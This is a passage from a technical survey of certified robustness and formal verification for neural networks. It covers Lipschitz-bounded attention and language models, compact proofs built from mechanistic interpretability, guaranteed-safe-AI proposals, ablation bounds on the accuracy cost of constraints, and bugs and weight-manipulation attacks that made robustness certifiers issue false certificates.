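Both searches can use the surrogate to choose what to evaluate next, but they base their conclusions only on real evaluations. Ma and Zhao prove that, under this rule, a bad surrogate can waste evaluations but cannot raise the rate of wrong certificates above the stated error rate. They also construct a case in which a search that treats predictions as measurements always certifies the wrong design.

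The 120-round audit can save money for a user who needs good designs but not necessarily the best one. In a search for neural-network designs in the top 1%, it cut the cost per certified design by a factor of 14 compared with random search, over a campaign of 100 designs and including the cost of the audit and the training data. A better search method would narrow that gap. The audit applies only to one trained surrogate and one source of candidates, and the user has to repeat it after retraining the surrogate or changing the goal. When Ma and Zhao changed the goal by switching image datasets, the minimum values from all 24 repeated audits held.

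## Transformers and learned world models

LipNeXt, the largest certified network described so far, does not use attention, the operation that defines a transformer. Language models are transformers, and so are many learned world models, which predict how an environment will respond to an action. Proving properties of these models requires changing either the form of attention or the method of proof.

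### Why attention has no Lipschitz constant

A transformer represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector. Attention replaces each vector with a weighted average of all the vectors in the sequence, multiplied by a matrix. In the standard form, the weight on token j in the average for token i is proportional to exp(qᵢ·kⱼ), where the query qᵢ is a linear function of token i's vector and the key kⱼ is a linear function of token j's.

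Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that this operation has no Lipschitz constant. Three one-dimensional tokens are enough to see why. Let their values be x, s and −s, and let all the matrices equal 1. The first token's output is then

f(x) = (x·exp(x²) + s·exp(sx) − s·exp(−sx)) / (exp(x²) + exp(sx) + exp(−sx)).

At x = 0 the three weights are equal and the output is 0. The slope there is 1/3 + 2s²/3, where the second term is the variance of the three tokens. The slope is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. With s = 100, moving x from 0 to 0.01 moves the output from 0 to 57.5. Since s has no upper limit, no finite constant works for every input.

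Limiting the size of the token vectors makes attention's Lipschitz constant finite. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) showed that the constant then grows no faster than the square root of the sequence length, so a text 100 times longer can make attention about ten times more sensitive. For extremely long sequences, a different bound applies that does not depend on length.

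Standard transformers limit the size of their tokens with layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. But Brau and colleagues point out that the sensitivity of this step grows without bound as the entries approach each other. It turns (δ, −δ) into (1, −1) and (−δ, δ) into (−1, 1), however small the positive number δ is.

### What the replacements change

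Kim and colleagues replace exp(qᵢ·kⱼ) with exp(−|qᵢ − kⱼ|²), up to a scaling factor, so that distant tokens get almost no weight. With this change, the slope at x = 0 in the example never exceeds 1.65, whatever s is. For N tokens of any size, their bound on the Euclidean Lipschitz constant grows like √N·log N.

The proof requires queries and keys to use the same matrix. Each token's query then equals its own key, so within one attention head no token can put more weight on another token than on itself. Standard attention has no such restriction, and a head that retrieves an earlier word may need to put nearly all its weight on that word.

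A newer design turns attention into a step of gradient descent, like the convex potential layer for images. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, compute

x − η·∇λ(x), where λ(x) is the logarithm of the average of exp(x·Ay) over the context tokens y.

The curvature of λ is the variance of Ay under the attention weights, the same quantity that made standard attention unbounded. This variance cannot exceed the largest value of |Ay|², so a step size η of at most 2 divided by that value never moves two inputs further apart. The drawback is that attention responds weakly to large tokens. If the largest |Ay| is 10, η is at most 0.02 and attention can shift a token by at most 0.2.

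Furuya and colleagues prove that transformers built this way can approximate any single-output function on bounded inputs that is 1-Lipschitz in the token and has a finite Lipschitz constant in the context. Like the density theorems for image classifiers, this result does not guarantee that training will find a good approximation. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has yet certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

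### Language models with an enforced bound

The main attempt to train a language model under a Lipschitz limit is by Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*. They measure each token's vector by its root-mean-square (RMS) size and change the architecture in three ways:

- An ordinary transformer layer adds a block's output to its input. Even if the block has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the sum can have a constant of 2, and 12 such layers can reach 4,096. With N layers, they use (1 − 1/N)·x + (1/N)·block(x) instead, which keeps the constant at 1.
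- Attention divides the products qᵢ·kⱼ by the dimension d instead of √d. After a further scaling by 1/3, its constant is at most 1, provided that no token's RMS size exceeds 1.
- They remove layer normalisation.

They also cap the norm of every weight matrix after each training step. Their optimiser, Muon, helps because the norm of each update is at most the learning rate η. If weight decay multiplies the matrix by 1 − λη at each step, its norm w can grow only until w = (1 − λη)w + η, which gives w = 1/λ. Weight decay therefore strictly limits the norm under Muon, but not under the more common AdamW optimiser.

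The table shows their results for models with 145 million parameters trained on web text. Accuracy is how often the model ranks the correct next token first. LipsFormer is an earlier Lipschitz transformer that does not limit the weights during training.

| Model | Cap on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary baseline | none | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 3.28 |
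| LipsFormer | none | 10¹³⁰ | 0.7 billion | 30.1% | 4.13 |
| Enforced | 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 5.05 |
| Enforced | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 3.57 |
| Enforced | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 3.28 |

A loss of 5.05 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 156 equally likely tokens, compared with 27 for the baseline. Matching the baseline took four times as much training text and a bound of 10²⁶⁴. A certificate based on that bound would cover only changes far smaller than a computer's rounding error.

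The bound of 10²⁶⁴ may be far above the true Lipschitz constant, because the calculation combines the worst case of every layer. Newhouse and colleagues suspect that the model operates far from that worst case, because its largest activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 for the baseline. But small activations do not prove low sensitivity. Searching for the most damaging input changes, as Revay and colleagues did for the F-16 models, would give a lower limit on the true constant.

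Even a Lipschitz bound of 10 barely limits how much changing one word can alter a model's output. Two embeddings (the vectors that represent words at the input) of RMS size 1 at right angles are 1.41 apart, so the bound allows the output to move by up to 14, while the 10-Lipschitz model's final scores have a scale of only 8. The bound is more useful for small numerical disturbances inside the model.

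Shallow models do better. A three-layer transformer with about 2 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy on Shakespeare's text. Its loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a larger ordinary model that may have been poorly tuned. The bound grows quickly with depth unless every weight norm is at most 1. No later language model appears to have matched an ordinary baseline with a much smaller bound.

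### Compact proofs

A Lipschitz bound uses the sizes of the weights but ignores the method the network has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to use that method to shorten proofs. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no other layers, to output the largest of four integers between 0 and 63. They aimed to prove a minimum accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 17 million) inputs, rather than stability around one input.

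An analysis of the weights found that the head gives each integer about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller one, then copies whatever it attends to. For the input 10, 20, 23, 25, the number 25 gets about 92% of the attention. This description serves as a surrogate for the network, but it is not exact, so a proof has to assume the worst case for everything the description leaves out.

They wrote 102 versions of the proof. The table shows some of them, with the average accuracy that each one guarantees.

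| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three distinct numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Check pairs of numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, bounding each part separately | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Simplify the direct path, with a crude error bound | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

The second proof uses the structure of a single attention head to show that if the model is right on certain simpler sequences built from an input's numbers, it must also be right on that input. This cuts the computation by a factor of about four million and lowers the proved accuracy by less than five points.

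The shorter proofs lose more because they consider parts of the network separately. Suppose one part contributes 0 when y = 0 and 10 when y = 1, while another contributes 10 when y = 0 and 0 when y = 1. Their sum is always 10, but adding their separate minimums gives 0. Interval bounds on the clipped line failed for the same reason. Gross and colleagues move the second part's average for each y into the first part before taking minimums, which gives the correct answer of 10 in this example. This change raises the accuracy they can prove from 34.9% to 70.2%.

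In the last row, the direct path is the connection that bypasses attention. It contributes almost nothing to the real model's answers, but the crude bound on its error is large enough to ruin the proof. Errors also multiply when matrices are approximated separately. The matrix that determines attention has one component about 620 times larger than the next, so a one-component approximation is very accurate. But that matrix is a product of smaller matrices, and approximating each one separately, then assuming the errors combine in the worst way, leaves no useful bound.

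Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied the idea to networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. They built an idealised network from their explanation, then bounded its margin for the right answer and how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. The proof counted the inputs where the margin was large enough that this difference could not change the answer, which is also how guarantee coverage is calculated. The method ran three times faster than trying all 14,400 inputs and proved at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Two earlier explanations of the same networks gave no useful bound, so the method can also show that an explanation is incomplete.

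Those gains are modest because the tasks are tiny. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) made a larger theoretical improvement for a network that adds numbers modulo 59. They found that its layer of 512 neurons approximates an integral, with each neuron supplying one rectangle under a curve. This let them use standard error bounds for numerical integration to bound the layer's error without running every input, in time proportional to the number of weights. However, they set a low standard for a useful bound, requiring only that the error be smaller than the integral.

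### Larger language models

The Lipschitz problem recurs at larger scale. Suppose a simpler model replaces each layer of a transformer, and each replacement adds an error of 0.01. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the total error after ten layers is at most 0.1. If the constants are 2, the bound is 10.2. *BlockCert* (2025), a method for extracting and checking transformer blocks, gets the smaller kind of bound only by assuming constants of at most 1, which nobody can yet prove for all the blocks of a real transformer.

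*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses the same layer-by-layer calculation to generate compact proofs automatically. A crosscoder describes the activity in all of a model's layers using one shared list of features. For a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the method gave a meaningful bound for a single layer but none for the whole model. Automation removes what used to be the main obstacle, writing each proof by hand, but the error terms are still too large.

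Rebuilding part of the model allows a stronger result. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) replaced the activation functions of a GPT-2-sized model with piecewise linear ones and removed layer normalisation, which raised its loss from 3.134 to 3.206. Somani then replaced an attention head with a short symbolic program and kept only three connections. A solver proved that this circuit chooses correctly between a single and a double closing quotation mark on 1,280 fixed prompts. It also proved that the choice stays the same under any change of up to 0.01 in each coordinate of the final internal vector.

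Running the circuit on the 1,280 prompts could have checked the choices, so the solver mainly adds the second proof. Both proofs apply to the rebuilt circuit, not the original model. For the almost identical task of matching brackets, a circuit was exact only when it kept all 144 attention heads.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) instead bounds the error of surrogates for unmodified layers. Researchers often explain a language model by training a simpler network to imitate one layer, then reading labelled features from the simpler network. Ladner and Althoff use neural network verifiers to bound how much this network can differ from the layer when synonyms replace words in a sentence. In GPT-2, the bound grew in later layers. Attacks also found large differences there, so loose bounds can explain the growth only partly, if at all.

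Training one imitation with the verifier's bound in the loss cut the proved difference by about 90%, but only two or three of its 20 most active features provably stayed active. This result may accurately reflect GPT-2, which changes its next-token prediction for 21% of single-synonym replacements. The guarantee also covers only one layer at a time, because the verifiers cannot yet follow a set of sentences through the whole model. The researchers therefore estimate the set of inputs to each layer from examples.

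*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes proof-based work on circuits as still limited to small models. Gross and colleagues suggested replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of typical behaviour, and *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) makes some progress on this. Its method calculates a network's average output from the weights, which is more efficient than sampling for wide networks with random weights. However, an average can hide rare failures, and trained networks do not have random weights.

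### Guaranteed safe AI

A proof that an AI system is safe to use has to cover the effects of the system's actions. Proving that a network has a small Lipschitz constant, or that it finds the largest of four numbers, is not enough. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining a world model that describes the system's environment, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee. The guarantee can be a proof that the system meets the specification or an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

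In either case, the guarantee is relative to the world model, which is a surrogate for reality. The main objection is that a model simple enough for a verifier may omit whatever causes the harm, and the proof would still be valid. The example from Mootz and colleagues showed that this can happen even when a surrogate predicts its own variables perfectly.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer a partial answer in their proposal. They require the world model to have only enough detail for the specification and the setting. They ask that it include every future effect that is relevant to the specification and, where feasible, overestimate what could go wrong. They also allow a set of world models, so that one proof can cover several possibilities.

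Overestimating works when the engineer can bound the error, but it restricts what the system may do. Suppose an AI controls a heater, and the temperature T, measured relative to the surroundings, follows T′ = u − 0.1T + d, where u is the heating rate and d is an unknown disturbance of size at most D. At a constant heating rate, the temperature can approach 10(u + D), so the AI must keep u below 10 − D to keep the temperature below 100. With D = 1 it can use rates below 9, with D = 5 only rates below 5, and with D = 10 it cannot heat at all. If a valve failure causes a disturbance larger than D, the proof no longer applies.

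Whether the answer succeeds therefore depends on the specification. For a heater, D can come from physics. For an assistant whose advice must not cause harm, the relevant effects include how people react to that advice, and nobody has equations or error bounds for those reactions. A narrower specification would be easier to prove but would rule out less harm.

A probabilistic guarantee is still limited by our confidence in the world models behind it. Suppose we are 99% confident that a set of world models contains the correct one, and every model in the set puts the risk of a violation at 0.1% or less. If we know nothing about the risk when the correct model is outside the set, the overall risk could be as high as about 1.1%. Even proving that the risk is zero in every model in the set would lower that limit only to 1%.

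Searching for plans makes errors in the world model more dangerous. An AI that looks for the plan with the best predicted result may find one that looks good only because the model is wrong. Ma and Zhao studied this selection effect in design problems. The error bound therefore has to hold for every plan the AI could choose.

The size of modern networks may be a smaller obstacle, because the verifier may not need to analyse the network. It could check each proposed plan against the world model and block any plan it cannot prove safe, much as Dovelos's program checks individual predictions from a surrogate. Faster verifiers would let the system act more often, but it would still lack a bound on the world model's error.

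## How to measure the trade-off fairly

Researchers usually report the accuracy lost to a constraint as one number, the accuracy of an unconstrained model minus that of a constrained one. This number depends on the constraint, which inputs the model has, how the researchers chose the test data and how carefully they tuned each model. Coverage figures can also be wrong because of errors in the program that computes the certificates.

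### The ablation bound

As the clipped-line example illustrated, constraining some of a model's inputs costs no more accuracy than dropping them would. To prove this, let A be the set of all available models, C the models that satisfy the constraint, and N the models that ignore the constrained inputs. N lies inside C, because a model that ignores an input automatically satisfies the constraint on it, and C lies inside A. The best model in a larger set is at least as good as the best in a smaller one, so the lowest errors R satisfy

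R(A) ≤ R(C) ≤ R(N).

Subtracting R(A) gives

0 ≤ R(C) − R(A) ≤ R(N) − R(A).

The middle term is the accuracy lost by imposing the constraint, and the right-hand term is the accuracy lost by deleting the constrained inputs, an experiment known as an ablation. Boris Kriuk proves this bound in *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap* and points out that many papers already report the ablation but do not compare the two losses. The proof works for any error measure. It also covers Lipschitz and convexity constraints on the chosen inputs, and penalties that are zero for a model that ignores those inputs.

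A constraint can reduce accuracy by as much as the bound allows. Let x be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the correct label be 1 when x = 0 and 0 when x = 1. An unconstrained model can always be right. A model whose output never falls as x rises must get at least one of the two cases wrong, so its error is at least ½. A model that ignores x gives the same answer in both cases, so its error is also ½. The constraint here requires the opposite of the true relationship, so it removes all the accuracy that x could add. A measured loss of accuracy close to the bound is therefore evidence against the constraint. But if the bound is close to zero, the loss must be small whether or not the constraint is correct.

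The bound is of little use when the constraint applies to every input, because a model that ignores every input gives the same output every time. For a Lipschitz classifier on CIFAR-10, the bound guarantees only that the best constrained network is at least 10% accurate, which is the accuracy of always guessing the same class.

Measured results can also violate the bound, because it compares the best model in each set of models. Training finds some other model, and a finite test set only estimates that model's error.

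### The wildfire study

Kriuk tested the bound on 26,681 records of fires in Eurasia, each labelled as a controlled burn, an uncontrolled burn or a wildfire. Because 89% of them are wildfires, a model that always predicts "wildfire" would be 89% accurate. The study therefore uses macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three classes. Each F1 score ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of fires in a class that the model identifies correctly with the share of its predictions for that class that are correct. Always predicting "wildfire" gives a macro-F1 of only 0.31.

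The models are boosted trees with identical settings. Their inputs are temperature, humidity, wind, precipitation, latitude and longitude. For each of the four weather inputs, the constraint lets predicted severity move in only one direction as the input increases, and that direction is estimated from the training data. Latitude and longitude are unconstrained. The table gives macro-F1 on test fires chosen at random.

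| | With coordinates | Without coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.8316 | 0.7358 |
| Constrained | 0.7843 | 0.3888 |
| Weather inputs removed | 0.7028 | 0.3132 |
| Cost of the constraint | 0.0473 | 0.3470 |
| Limit from the ablation bound | 0.1288 | 0.4226 |

Coordinates alone score 0.7028, so a constrained model that has them can rely on location and lose little. Without them, it has to use the weather inputs, and the constraint removes 82% of what those inputs add to the score, compared with 37% when coordinates are available. Taking the constraint's directions from textbooks instead of the data gives almost the same losses, 0.0501 with coordinates and 0.3516 without.

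Some of the larger gap between the unconstrained and constrained models' scores probably comes from the random test sample. An unconstrained model may learn to recognise places from their weather, which helps if the test fires are close to the training fires. Kriuk also divided the map into blocks two degrees wide and tested each model only on blocks left out of its training data. Without coordinates, the unconstrained model's score fell from 0.7358 to 0.5030, and the gap fell from 0.3470 to 0.1317.

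The size of the blocks matters too. The next table is for models that have coordinates.

| Block width | Unconstrained | Constrained | Coordinates only | Cost | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 0.6534 | 0.6078 | 0.5592 | 0.0456 | 0.0942 |
| 2° | 0.6029 | 0.5850 | 0.5602 | 0.0179 | 0.0427 |
| 5° | 0.5854 | 0.5625 | 0.5670 | 0.0229 | 0.0184 |
| 10° | 0.5218 | 0.5357 | 0.5168 | −0.0139 | 0.0050 |

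The constraint appears to improve accuracy at 10°. But at 5° the constrained model scores lower than the one that uses only coordinates, which breaks the bound, so errors in training and testing must be large enough to matter here. To estimate their size, Kriuk collected 318 comparisons in which one set of models contains the other, so the larger set should score at least as well. The larger set scored worse in 18 of them, by up to 0.0220.

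Differences smaller than that are not meaningful, and the accuracy losses at 2° and 10° are both smaller. At 5° the loss is slightly above 0.0220, but the limit is below that value, so the 5° experiment could not have measured the accuracy lost to any constraint on the weather inputs. Only the 1° result is clear. The real noise level may be higher still, because Kriuk trained every model with the same random seed.

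Before training any constrained model, researchers can therefore run a quick check by training two unconstrained models, one with the inputs in question and one without. If the two scores differ by less than the noise, researchers cannot use the data to measure how much a constraint on those inputs reduces accuracy.

Enforcing a property can also reduce accuracy only slightly even when the unconstrained model lacks that property. In about 48% of the cases where changing a weather input noticeably affected the unconstrained model with coordinates, the effect went against the textbook direction. Enforcing the textbook directions still reduced accuracy by at most 0.055, because accuracy hardly depended on the weather inputs.

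All these figures measure accuracy, not coverage. The constrained trees are monotone at every input by construction, but nobody has established how often the severity of real fires is monotone in the weather, so the coverage of the guarantee is unknown. The bound does not limit the loss of coverage, because it assumes that every model is measured in the same way. A constraint often makes a better certificate available, and coverage can then rise.

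### Certifiers that were wrong

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports three flaws in the code that Leino, Wang and Fredrikson released with a well-known 2021 method for training and certifying Lipschitz networks. The flaws could produce false certificates.

The most damaging flaw is in the power method, which estimates the norm of a layer with weight matrix M. The method repeatedly multiplies a random vector by MᵀM, which turns the vector towards the direction that M stretches most. After each step, the code divides the vector by its length plus 10⁻⁹, a term added to avoid dividing by zero. If the weights are small, the length can be less than 10⁻⁹, and the added term then shrinks the vector at every step. For a layer with a single weight of 10⁻⁵, the estimated norm was about 6% too low.

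An attacker can make the error much larger by repeatedly halving the weights in one layer and doubling those in the next, which leaves the network's output practically unchanged. Tobler and colleagues did this to an ordinary classifier of handwritten digits, and the code then computed a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58. But they found successful attacks within that radius on 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, so at most 13.2% were robust.

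The code also mishandled ties. To find the runner-up class, it discarded every class with the same score as the winner. If all the scores were equal, no classes remained and the code certified the output at any radius, even though the input lies exactly on the decision boundary.

The remaining flaw comes from floating-point arithmetic, which stores numbers with limited range and precision. When the weights were around 10⁻³⁸, the calculated Lipschitz constant rounded to zero, and the code certified every output.

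Even without bugs, the power method is unsafe for certification because it approaches the spectral norm from below, whereas Gram iteration approaches it from above. Gram iteration replaces the matrix M with MᵀM several times, takes the square root of the sum of the resulting matrix's squared entries, and then takes one more square root for each replacement. The result is never less than the spectral norm of the original matrix. For diag(2, 0.5), whose norm is 2, the estimate is 2.06 with no replacements, 2.002 with one and 2.000004 with two. Stopping early makes the certified radius smaller than necessary but cannot make the certificate false.

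Tobler and colleagues used Gram iteration and exact fractions in a new certifier, and proved its code correct with an automated program verifier. At radius 0.3, it certified 95.74% of the digit images, compared with 95.76% for the original code on the same network. Correctness therefore barely reduced the share of images certified, but it did add computing time. Bounding a CIFAR-10 network took 19 hours.

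Their proof assumes that the network also computes in exact arithmetic. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) showed that rounding inside the network can make even this certifier wrong. For normally trained networks, the false certificates Murray found had radii of about two millionths or less, too small to matter in practice. A search at the usual radii found no false certificates.

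An attacker who controls the weights can do more. Murray added 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit network and adjusted the output layer to cancel it. In exact arithmetic, this changes almost nothing. But near 1,000,000, the usual 32-bit format can represent only multiples of 0.0625, so the cancellation leaves large rounding errors. The altered network was still 98.33% accurate and the certifier approved 9,549 images, but Murray found false certificates for 24 of them. The same attack on a CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of its total.

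Murray's own certifier adds a bound on the rounding error. The certified share then drops only from 95.7% to 95.5% for the original digit network, but from 46.1% to 18.9% for CIFAR-10. Measuring the rounding errors with a more precise copy of the network raises the CIFAR-10 figure to 33.0%, and running the network in 64-bit arithmetic removes the loss. The new certifier is also much faster, taking 19.5 seconds to bound the CIFAR-10 network's norms.

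General-purpose verifiers have had similar problems. *SoundnessBench* (2024) describes networks with 206 planted counterexamples, which are inputs that violate the property but are hard for attacks to find. Testing on these networks exposed bugs in three well-established verifiers, including α,β-CROWN. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the field's annual competition, one tool gave 55 answers that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample, another gave five, a third gave two, and the other four gave none. Some counterexamples were valid on one computer but not on another, because the two rounded differently.

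*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organisers have since tightened the rules. A counterexample's input must now satisfy the stated limits exactly. If the network's output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample does not count as evidence against another tool's proof. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and an undecided case scores zero.

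### What a comparison should report

These cases suggest what readers need in order to judge a claimed trade-off:

- The accuracy of an unconstrained model of the same size, tuned with the same effort. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, show why the same applies to competing constrained methods. In published results for handwritten digits at radius 0.3, interval training (IBP) had 8.2% more certified error than the best newer method. After equal tuning, the difference was 2.5%.
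- If the constraint applies to only some inputs, the accuracy of a model without those inputs, and an estimate of the noise.
- Accuracy and coverage at several strengths of the constraint. In the *LiST* experiments, loosening the Lipschitz limit from 1 to 4 raised both clean and certified accuracy. Testing only the tighter limit would have made Lipschitz networks look much worse than they are.
- Certified accuracy, accuracy under attack and the share of undecided cases. In exact arithmetic, Murray could certify 46.1% of the CIFAR-10 images, and attacks succeeded on 33.4%. The other 20.5% were undecided. The certified figure alone would not show how many of the remaining images were vulnerable and how many merely lacked a proof.
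- The domain, including the size of the permitted changes and the source of the test cases. For a surrogate, this should include whether the proof applies to the real system or only to the model.
- The verification time, the time limit and the arithmetic that the proof assumes. A longer limit can turn undecided cases into certified ones without any change to the network.

### Testing a published table against the list

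The main table in CTBench reports more than most. These are some of its CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, for changes of up to 2/255 in each pixel value.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.3 | – | – |
| Adversarial | 88.7 | about 0 | 72.4 |
| IBP | 67.5 | 56.0 | 56.1 |
| SABR | 77.9 | 63.6 | 65.6 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8 | 64.4 | 67.7 |

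All the networks have the same architecture, so their clean accuracies are comparable. MTL-IBP loses about 12 points relative to ordinary training, while adversarial training loses fewer than three and holds up better under attack. Most of MTL-IBP's loss therefore seems to come from making the network provable rather than robust.

The last two columns show how many correctly classified images are undecided. For MTL-IBP this is only 3.3%, so a better verifier could certify few more. For adversarial training it is nearly all of the 72.4%, but the "about 0" is based on ten images, none of which the verifier could certify within 1,000 seconds. At 95% confidence, ten failures out of ten are compatible with a true share of up to 26%. De Palma tested a similar network and certified 1.2% of images, which suggests that the real figure is close to zero.

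The largest gap is that the table gives only one result per method at each radius, rather than a curve of certified accuracy against clean accuracy. Methods such as MTL-IBP have a setting that trades one for the other, but a user who needs 85% clean accuracy cannot tell from the table how much certified accuracy would remain. The chosen settings also may not be the best ones, since the SABR network that Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos re-tuned did better on both measures.

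The table gives no certified accuracy or accuracy under attack for the ordinary network, so it does not show how much robustness was gained for the 12 points of accuracy lost. It states the time limit but not the average time per image. The proofs cover only small, independent changes to pixels, not blur or changes in lighting. Mao and colleagues tested such corruptions separately and found that certified training helped with some and hurt with others. The table also does not show whether the proofs allow for rounding, which eliminated more than half of the certificates for Murray's CIFAR-10 network.
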